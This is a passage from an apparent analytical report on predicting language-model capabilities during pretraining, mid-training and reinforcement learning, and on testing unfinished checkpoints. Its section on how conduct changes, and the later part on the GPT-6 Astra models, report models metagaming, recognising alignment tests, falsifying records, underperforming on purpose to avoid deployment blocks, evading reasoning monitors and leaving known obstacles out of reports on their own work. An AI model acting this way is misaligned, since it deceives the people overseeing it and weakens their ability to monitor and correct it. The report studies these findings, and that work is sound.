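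Loss is thus a fairly good guide to average scores within one run, as long as the developer keeps training on the same kind of text. It is a weak guide to any single ability, and weaker still when the data change. Finished models are even harder to compare because fine-tuning and similar training can shift scores considerably without changing the pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out.

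### What the mid-training stage adds

ZGCM-1's developers followed 4.2 trillion tokens of general pretraining with a 600-billion-token mid-training stage. Code and mathematics each made up about 20% of the mid-training data, and the rest included worked reasoning, questions with answers, and records of models using tools.

To measure the effect, the developers took checkpoints from different points in training, gave each the same short fine-tuning and then tested them:

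| Test | Skill | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ | Short programs, strictly checked | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 44.2% | 72.6% |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the last checkpoint went through the fine-tuning examples three times and the others only twice. The same checkpoint also scored anywhere from 65.0% to 73.8% on HumanEval+, depending on which of three filtered versions of the fine-tuning data the developers trained it on. But the 30-point rise across mid-training is much larger than that range, and one extra pass is unlikely to account for most of it.

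Some of the gain probably isn't new knowledge. At the end of general pretraining, the model scored about 60% on MMLU questions when the developers tested it directly, but only 44% after the short fine-tuning. The two tests used different questions and formats, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the fine-tuning failed to bring out some of the model's knowledge, or damaged it. The mid-training text contained many questions with answers, so the model may have become better at using what it knew to answer questions.

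Extrapolating from general pretraining would have missed most of this improvement, since the last 1.7 trillion tokens of that stage added only 7 points on HumanEval. A checkpoint from before mid-training may therefore still improve a lot in mathematics and programming, while one from after it has much less room to improve before RL.

### How quickly a checkpoint learns something new

Longer pretraining also reduces the training a model needs to learn a new task, a benefit that ordinary test scores don't measure. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, using three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B saved after about 2.1, 21 and 210 billion tokens.

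The task was to choose the next step of a proof from a list of rules about invented properties, such as being "zorbi". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Problems were harder when the model had to search more steps ahead to tell the right path from a wrong one. Training started with one step and added another each time the model reached 98% accuracy.

The checkpoint with 210 billion tokens of pretraining needed about a ninth as much compute as the 2.1-billion-token checkpoint to master 24 steps. With a budget of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, the 210-billion-token checkpoint reached 57 steps and both earlier checkpoints reached 27. An untrained model needed about eight times as much compute as the earliest checkpoint to master 8 steps.

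These results come from one small model, one artificial task and one run per checkpoint, but they suggest that two checkpoints with similar scores could respond quite differently to later training. A developer can test this by giving both the same short training on a new task and comparing how fast they improve.

### When longer pretraining does harm

More pretraining doesn't always make a model a better starting point for fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model improved all the way to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion, by about 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on standard question-answering tests. It performed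 about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. As pretraining continues, a change of the same size to the parameters does more damage to what the model has learned. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of small models, and the loss rose more in models that had trained longer. At first the gains from further pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but eventually they did not. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect, and larger learning rates made the turning point come earlier.

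The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one run with a decaying learning rate, so the later ones had also trained with smaller updates. The smaller updates, rather than the number of tokens, could have made them more fragile. To test this, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch and let the learning rate decay to zero in every run. The harm still appeared, which is good evidence that the learning-rate schedule isn't the only cause. But these models were tiny, and some had trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

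It is still unclear whether large models are harmed in the same way. OLMo-1B began to show harm at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues found none in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the harm depends on this ratio, the risk is greatest for heavily overtrained small models such as Llama 3 8B, with almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and much lower for large ones such as Llama 3.1 405B. The harm does not conflict with the faster learning of the later Pythia checkpoint, which had been trained on just 150 tokens per parameter.

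A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but it can also limit how much the model learns from the new examples. Springer and colleagues left the effect on RL to future work, so their results don't show that longer pretraining would weaken a reasoning model. A developer worried about this can fine-tune several checkpoints from the same run, choose the best learning rate for each, and check whether the latest one still performs best.

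## Judging how much further reinforcement learning will add

Developers can forecast how a pretraining run will end because the loss falls smoothly and many earlier runs have followed the same formulas. Forecasts of reinforcement learning (RL) have a much shorter record. Developers measure progress in RL by the share of tasks a model solves, which depends on the tasks they chose and can't go above 100%.

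### One step of reinforcement learning

Many open reasoning models use some version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that DeepSeek published in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run in which the model received 32 questions with checkable answers at each step and wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in total. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A program then checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a higher score to attempts that passed.

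The software next compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. It reinforces a useless detour in a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem. Such errors average out only over many attempts.

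If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts. RL therefore works best on tasks of medium difficulty, and a developer needs harder tasks as the model improves.

GRPO also limits how far an update can go. It stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from what it was when the model wrote the attempt, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

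Writing the attempts takes most of the chip time but only about a quarter of the arithmetic. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes through the model, one after another, while the update can process the whole attempt at once. A few very long attempts can also delay a batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on 80 GB200 chips that used 64 to write attempts and 16 to update the model.

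### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later open runs

DeepSeek's run was the first openly documented case of RL on this scale. The company applied RL to the DeepSeek-V3 base model without any supervised fine-tuning. It called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero and tracked its progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, the model's average accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or from about 5 problems solved to about 21. In the version *Nature* published in September 2025, the final figure is 77.9%. The model reached 86.7% when it attempted each problem many times and its most common answer was scored.

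The higher figure probably comes from a change late in the run. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the limit, and both the accuracy and the length of the attempts jumped. The chart in the first version ends at around step 8,000, but the run continued to step 10,400. Extending the chart's curve would not have predicted the jump, because DeepSeek changed the conditions of the run.

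DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. This was less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million chip-hours used to pretrain the base model, but it produced a gain in contest mathematics that further pretraining could hardly have matched.

Later open runs show how much depends on the training method and its settings. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and measured its accuracy on the same contest. It reached 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with several changes, including removing questions on which all attempts got the same score. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and about twice as many training steps.

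An extended run can help some skills much more than others. In December 2025, the American institute Ai2 reported that it had continued RL on its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 chips. This took about 113,000 chip-hours, more than R1-Zero's entire run. The model gained more than 5 points on AIME mathematics problems and more than 20 on a test of following precise instructions, so the mathematics score alone would not have shown how much the extra training helped.

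### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tried to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GB200 chip-hours in all, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems from the training collection, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted this curve to the share of correct attempts:

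R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the score before RL, and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. The score rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours out of the fit because the earliest scores made the fit unstable.

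An invented example shows why the ceiling matters. Two runs both start at 20%. Run X has a ceiling of 50%, a midpoint of 4,000 chip-hours and a steepness of 1. Run Y has a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 8,000 chip-hours and a steepness of 0.9.

| Chip-hours | Run X | Run Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 2,000 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4,000 | 35.0% | 35.7% |
| 8,000 | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| 32,000 | 46.7% | 55.0% |
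| 100,000 | 48.8% | 60.8% |

Ordinary variation between tests could hide the difference between X and Y until 4,000 chip-hours, but by 100,000 the runs are 12 points apart. A developer that chose its recipe from short trials could easily pick X, especially if X happened to score slightly higher in them. From 32,000 chip-hours onwards, tripling the compute adds 2 points to X and 6 to Y, so the gain from extra chips depends heavily on the recipe.

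Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes that led at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones. Allowing the model about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of about 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling, which fits the jump in DeepSeek's run. Larger batches had a similar effect. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached roughly the same ceiling.

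One of the largest gains came from calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips that generate the attempts and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The higher precision reduced this mismatch. A developer that moves its RL to new chips with lower-precision number formats could lose performance to the same kind of mismatch, and more training would not recover it.

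The forecasts were accurate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their final recipe, ScaleRL, and the scores over the next 50,000 followed it closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict the score up to about 45,000. Repeated runs suggested an error of about 2 points in the estimated ceiling. The larger model also had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final score using about a sixth of the RL compute, so a better base model can help more than a longer RL stage.

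This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast an RL run with a fixed recipe and fixed tasks, but weaker evidence about frontier models. The 100,000-hour run used less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the total if its chips had run at their full BF16 peak throughout. That is about a thousandth of the main estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In the best-documented forecast, the final budget was also only twice the budget used for the fit, while OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of at least ten thousand.

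The ceiling also applies only to one set of problems, which resembled the training problems. A developer that adds harder tasks, new tools or longer attempts starts a new curve. When an executive says that RL is "still improving", they may be describing the steep part of one curve or the start of another, and outsiders rarely have the scores to tell which.

### Whether the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that RL is an inefficient use of compute for improving a model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he examined two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows accuracy on the AIME against RL compute, and the other shows it against the compute the model uses to reason before it answers. By his reading, a hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in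 RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Getting a 60-point gain from RL would take about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

By earlier estimates, a model would need about 1,000 times as much thinking to match the benefit of the hundredfold increase in pretraining between GPT generations. Ord reasoned that if RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, matching that benefit would take a millionfold increase in RL.

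Developers could ignore this while RL was a tiny share of training compute. Ord argued that the gains that took little extra compute were now mostly over, since xAI had presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

In another 2025 essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord offered a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens or more and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. He estimated that a model learns a thousand to a million times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining.

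The information argument is the weaker of the two. Most of the information in web text, such as which of two synonyms an author preferred, is of little use for any given task. In reinforcement learning, a single bit can record whether a program the model wrote works, which is what the developer wants to improve. R1-Zero gained more than 50 points on the AIME with a small fraction of the chip time that pretraining had taken, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered.

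Ord's reading of the charts is stronger, but it rests on a few data points from one contest and one developer, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. A percentage score also can't rise in a straight line forever. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve whose middle looks almost straight when compute is plotted in powers of ten, as in Ord's charts. The curve then flattens, so for a fixed recipe their result is even more pessimistic than his.

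But training recipes can also improve. The precision fix raised a ceiling by nine points with almost no extra compute, and *DAPO* made similar gains. OpenAI's models also improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Ord is probably right that each further multiple of RL compute adds less capability and costs more. This is a good reason to doubt that larger RL budgets alone can sustain the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025. His exchange rates are too uncertain to predict what a particular model will gain from another month of training.

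### New abilities or better use of old ones

How much further RL will add also depends on whether it can build new abilities out of old ones or only makes a model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do. If it only improves reliability, the base model sets a limit. Otherwise, the limit may be much higher.

Researchers usually test whether RL has given a model new abilities by letting it attempt each problem many times. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL might raise its success rate to 60%, which looks like a new ability in an ordinary test with one attempt per problem but makes little difference when the model has 256 attempts.

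*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. RL had made the models favour approaches that often worked and less likely to try others that occasionally solve a hard problem. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small *EvoLM* models.

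Nvidia's researchers objected that such runs were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. This contradicts the claim that RL can never add anything, but it doesn't show how much RL can add to a frontier model, because the starting model was small and had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers.

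Mathematics contests also favour the base model, which was trained on many worked solutions. But if a task takes a hundred steps with tools and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it would need about 38,000 attempts on average to finish once, so calling the ability "already present" has little practical meaning.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that both solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. They gave both the same RL, with rewards for correct answers. In their best runs, one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Their scores before RL were therefore almost no help in predicting how much they would improve.

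Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints with random rewards, scoring each answer by coin toss. Earlier work had found that even this can improve some models, but researchers disagreed about why. Some suspected that the models had seen the test problems during pretraining. Mao and colleagues generated their own problems, so that is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with RL, even when the rewards were correct. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. After mid-training began, some runs made large gains with random rewards too. By then, the model apparently had most of what it needed to solve the problems and only had to start using it.

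To check whether the later checkpoints simply wrote better attempts, the researchers stored the attempts of two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the mid-training stage. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, 16 times:

| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Best score after | Average gain |
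|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same attempts and the same rewards, so the difference lies in the model. But the best scores are misleading on their own. The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, and since the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5, the other 15 averaged less than half a point. Random rewards usually did very little there, and the one large gain was luck. The result in the last row is more solid, because the average gain is nearly 12 points even without the best run.

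The prompt also mattered. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, training raised a later checkpoint's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random tokens contain no mathematics to learn from, so training must have brought out something the model had already learned.

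These results support the view that RL often brings out existing abilities, at least for simple arithmetic in a model of modest size, but they don't rule out that RL with correct rewards can do more. The pair of checkpoints at 3.5% is more useful for judging an unfinished model. A developer can't measure the value of RL from the base model's score. It can instead run a short RL trial on the latest checkpoint, and it should repeat the trial after mid-training.

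### How conduct changes

RL also changes how a model behaves, sometimes in ways that nobody set out to reward. As R1-Zero trained, its attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to many thousands, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek rewarded right answers and a simple format, and the model learned to check its work because that led to more right answers. It also began to mix languages within a single chain of reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to read.

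Some of the changes affect how far developers can trust their own tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined a period of capabilities-focused RL that came before any safety training of o3, one of its reasoning models. It gave successive checkpoints a set of alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might lie, cheat or break a rule. The share of answers in which the model recognised such a test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering skill, the share stayed at zero.

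On both kinds of test, the model increasingly reasoned about how someone would score or monitor its work, a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming. In one case, it considered whether hidden tests would run after it handed in its code. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

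In one test, the model's reasoning about being tested increased over training when it learned that a score above a certain level would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. There was no such increase when a score below that level would block deployment instead.

More metagaming did not simply mean better or worse conduct. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board, the rate of misconduct went up and down during RL and ended close to where it began. The training that followed then changed the results in different directions:

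| Test | Metagaming, late in this RL period | Metagaming, released o3 | Misconduct, late in this RL period | Misconduct, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

A checkpoint's behavior midway through RL is therefore a poor predictor of how the finished model will behave. The fall in the first row is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about the scoring or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

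Less detail is available for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a slight increase in written metagaming over training. The increase varied between datasets, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's control over its written reasoning changed much more. OpenAI measures this control by asking a model to reason in an odd way, such as in alternating capital and small letters or without certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

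Unlike in earlier models, the model's control over its written reasoning grew especially during RL. This worries OpenAI because a model with such control could hide its intentions from the people and programs that monitor it. The company is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward particular kinds of written reasoning, and it found that as this control grew, the model also got better at solving tasks without writing any reasoning.

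The card also compares finished models on simulated coding work, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. The two models differ in more than their RL, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase came from RL.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

The Astra models seem ideal for observing continued RL on a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month, it reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing the New York Times). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

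Judging by the version numbers, it looks as if OpenAI applied more and more RL to one base model, but the numbers aren't proof. A company can give a new number to a model with a new base, an old base with more pretraining, or changes only in the later stages of training. Unless OpenAI confirms that the versions share a base, it isn't sound to fit a curve through them to predict the gains from more RL.

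OpenAI announced in early September that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, that the model's results in mathematics and other tests were unprecedented, and that it was still improving. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* identifies this model as GPT-6.1 and infers that OpenAI can train such a model largely within a week. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the model or say what the training started from. If it started from a checkpoint that had already been through months of pretraining, the week covers only the latest stage, and the speed is much less surprising.

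OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also reports a 9-point gain on a test of scientific work. These are OpenAI's own figures, from tests it chose to highlight.

The outside testing company Artificial Analysis measured a similar gain. On its index, which combines many tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and GPT-6 Astra about 57, as Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports. The average cost of a task fell from $6.24 to $4.00. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older Astra at $1.01 per task. Lower token prices explain part of Astra's drop in cost, but the new model also wrote 22% fewer tokens in one of OpenAI's internal tests while scoring 6.2 points higher.

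Ord argued that much of the gain from RL comes from longer reasoning, which users must pay for each time. Between these two versions, scores rose even though the reasoning became shorter. RL, a better base model or some other change could have been responsible.

Progress also differed between skills. thezvi, who reviewed the system card for GPT-6.2, found a very large improvement on a test of speeding up a small language model's training. Scores on high-level biology tests fell slightly, and outside testers disagreed about whether the model had improved in biology and cybersecurity. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the biology tests and deliberately underperformed, but an ordinary lack of progress could have produced the same scores.

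Some later training may not be meant to raise scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training GPT-6 Astra to more reliably refuse harmful requests about hacking, and to respect safety restrictions. More refusals can lower a test score without any loss of ability. Conduct can also get worse between versions. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

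The time between releases is an equally rough guide to how much RL a model has had. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused work on Astra models that did not yet meet its new safeguards, so the eleven weeks between the two releases can't be counted as eleven weeks of training. An outsider can reasonably conclude that OpenAI improved its best public model by about five index points in that time, and that the improvement was uneven. Only OpenAI can estimate how much of the improvement came from RL and how much more RL would add.

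## Testing a model before its training has finished

A developer can test any checkpoint, and outsiders can too if the developer gives them access. But a low score may only mean that the learning rate has not decayed, that the model can't yet follow instructions, or that it was unlucky in a small number of attempts. Testers have to choose suitable checkpoints, make them comparable, bring out their capabilities, run enough attempts, and report how uncertain the result is.

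### Choosing the checkpoints

The most useful checkpoints are those saved before and after a planned change, such as a new kind of training text or the start of RL. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine checkpoints from five stages of one model's pretraining, including some saved two-thirds of the way through a stage. Checkpoints from the same stage have trained on the same kind of text, so differences between them mostly reflect longer training, while differences between stages also reflect whatever the developer changed.

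Testers should choose the checkpoints before they see any scores. Suppose each of ten checkpoints would answer half of all possible questions correctly. On a test with 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 58%. A developer that announced only this score would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 8 points. Testing that checkpoint again on new questions would correct the error.

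Testers also have to record which version they tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how some people thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the published tests had used an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April 2026 was much stronger.

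### Making checkpoints comparable

Qi and colleagues measured how misleading an unfinished checkpoint can be. Qi and colleagues took checkpoints after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run. They also trained separate models on only 20 and 40 billion tokens, with complete learning-rate decay. All four models went through the same brief fine-tuning before they attempted the two easiest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems:

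| Model | Standard tests, average | Level 1, one attempt | Level 1, 16 attempts | Level 2, one attempt | Level 2, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, full run | 46.4% | 2.8% | 17.9% | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.1% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, full run | 49.4% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.1% | 1.4% | 9.4% | 2.7% | 8.7% |

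The checkpoints scored lower on every measure. The gap on the standard tests was only about 0.3 points, but with 16 attempts per problem, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many level 1 problems as the model that completed its full run. The scores for one attempt are too low to be of much use. Level 1 has 437 problems, so the first two rows differ on that level by one correct answer.

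The later checkpoint did three points better than the earlier one on the standard tests but also solved fewer problems in 16 attempts, so the model could appear to be getting worse to anyone who saw only the mathematics scores. The decline more likely comes from the state of the checkpoint, or from chance in the fine-tuning, than from longer training, because the two full runs scored almost the same. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap between checkpoints and full runs to stopping training before the learning rate has decayed and the model has seen some data again. These were small models that could barely do the problems, so the gap may be a different size in a frontier model.

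A short learning-rate decay on a copy of the checkpoint is the most direct remedy, but it takes the most compute. Halfway through a 90-day run, a decay of the usual length takes 5 to 11 days on all the chips, or 50 to 110 days on a tenth of them, so it is practical only a few times per run. A shorter decay takes less time but provides less of the benefit.

The text used during the decay also affects the score. Developers often switch to better text at that point, so the decay and the text both raise the score. In the stage where Qin and colleagues combined the two, the average score on ordinary tests rose by 2.31 points over the last third of the stage, compared with 0.25 points or less in the other stages they examined. To compare two checkpoints, a developer has to give both the same decay on the same text.

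Averaging the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints takes storage and a little computing, but no further training. The average only approximates the result of an actual learning-rate decay, and it lags slightly behind the newest checkpoint because it includes older parameters. The method works only for checkpoints that share most of their training, because the parameters of separately trained models don't correspond to each other.

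Brief fine-tuning gets a base model to answer questions in the expected form, but it doesn't replace the decay. All four models in the table had been briefly fine-tuned, and the gap remained. Fine-tuning takes little compute, but the developer has to repeat it for every checkpoint, and the developers of ZGCM-1 found that the choice of examples can change a score by several points.

A developer that wants to predict how the finished model will perform should run the learning-rate decay on the checkpoint before testing it. If it has no time for that, it can compare the checkpoint with one from the same point in its previous model's training, since both lack the gains from the decay. To learn how dangerous the current checkpoint would be if stolen, the developer should first apply every improvement that takes little time or compute, because a thief could do the same.

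### Testing a base model as an agent

Many of the abilities that matter most for safety involve long tasks with tools, such as repairing software or breaking into a network. To test them, engineers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that presents the task, runs the model's commands and returns the results. Scaffolds are usually designed for finished models that follow instructions and write commands in a fixed format. A base model may instead write more instructions or write commands that the scaffold can't read, and it will fail even if it is capable of doing the task.

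Qin and colleagues, at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, got around this without changing the model's parameters. Their method, ASAP, presents the task as an unfinished document, which a base model has learned to continue. The document looks like the log of a programmer's session. Each entry has some brief reasoning, then a command between tags. The first three entries come from a finished model's work on the same task. They show the format and may open a relevant file, but they don't contain the solution.

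The base model then writes its next reasoning and command. The scaffold stops it there, runs the command, adds the output to the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps. If the model tries to submit its work without changing any files, or repeats the same command, the scaffold adds one short hint. If the model does the same thing again, the scaffold ends the attempt.

Such details greatly affect the score. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, solved 33% of a sample of programming tasks with this format but only 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format. Without the three opening entries, it solved 24%. With more than three, some of the openings gave away parts of the solution. Another base model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 22% of the full set of tasks with one scaffold and 33% with another, while an older model did worse with the second. A failure in one set-up is therefore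 weak evidence that a checkpoint lacks an ability.

Qin and colleagues used ASAP to follow their own mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the model has to fix a real fault in a public software project. Each checkpoint attempted every task eight times. The table compares the change in its success rate over the last third of each stage with the change in its average on more than a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code:

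| Stage | Training | ASAP, change in points | Ordinary tests, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Learning-rate decay, better text with questions and answers | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | Records of agents at work, longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | More such records, still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

In stages 1 and 3, the model became a better agent while its average score on the ordinary tests hardly changed. With 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in stage 4 is less certain, because variation between attempts alone gives it a standard error of up to about one point. The table also somewhat exaggerates the contrast between the agent test and the ordinary tests, because an average over many tests tends to change less than the score on a single test.

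The success rate rose most during stage 3, from 10.2% to 27.3%. It then reached 30.0% after stage 4 and 30.7% after stage 5, which lengthened the texts again. Stage 3 introduced both the agent records and longer texts, and either could have contributed to the large rise. The stage 2 checkpoint may also have scored low because the logs were longer than any text it had trained on.

The logs also show where attempts broke down. During stage 2, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, but at the end of the stage only 36% of attempts produced a code change the scaffold could apply. After stage 3, 64% did, and the model tested its work in 66% of attempts. The model had mainly learned to use the interface in stage 2, then learned to carry the task through in stage 3. Tests that score only a final answer can't distinguish between these improvements.

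ASAP is less useful for predicting the finished model. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, solved 34% and 38% of the tasks. The finished versions, with an ordinary scaffold, solved 49% and 74%. In hindsight, the logs contained a hint that MiMo would improve more. Its base model submitted no change in 35% of attempts, but when it did submit one, that change was correct 58% of the time, compared with 44% for Qwen. Later training almost eliminated MiMo's empty submissions. Two models are far too few to establish a rule, but a checkpoint that fails mostly because it doesn't finish its attempts may have more room to improve than its score suggests.

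An experiment by Qin and colleagues shows that ASAP can also underestimate weak models. They fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples. Their ranking stayed the same, but the two weakest models gained about 12 points and the other two about 3. If early checkpoints of a single run behave like the weak models, part of the rise that ASAP measures comes from the model getting better at taking the test.

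### How many attempts a comparison needs

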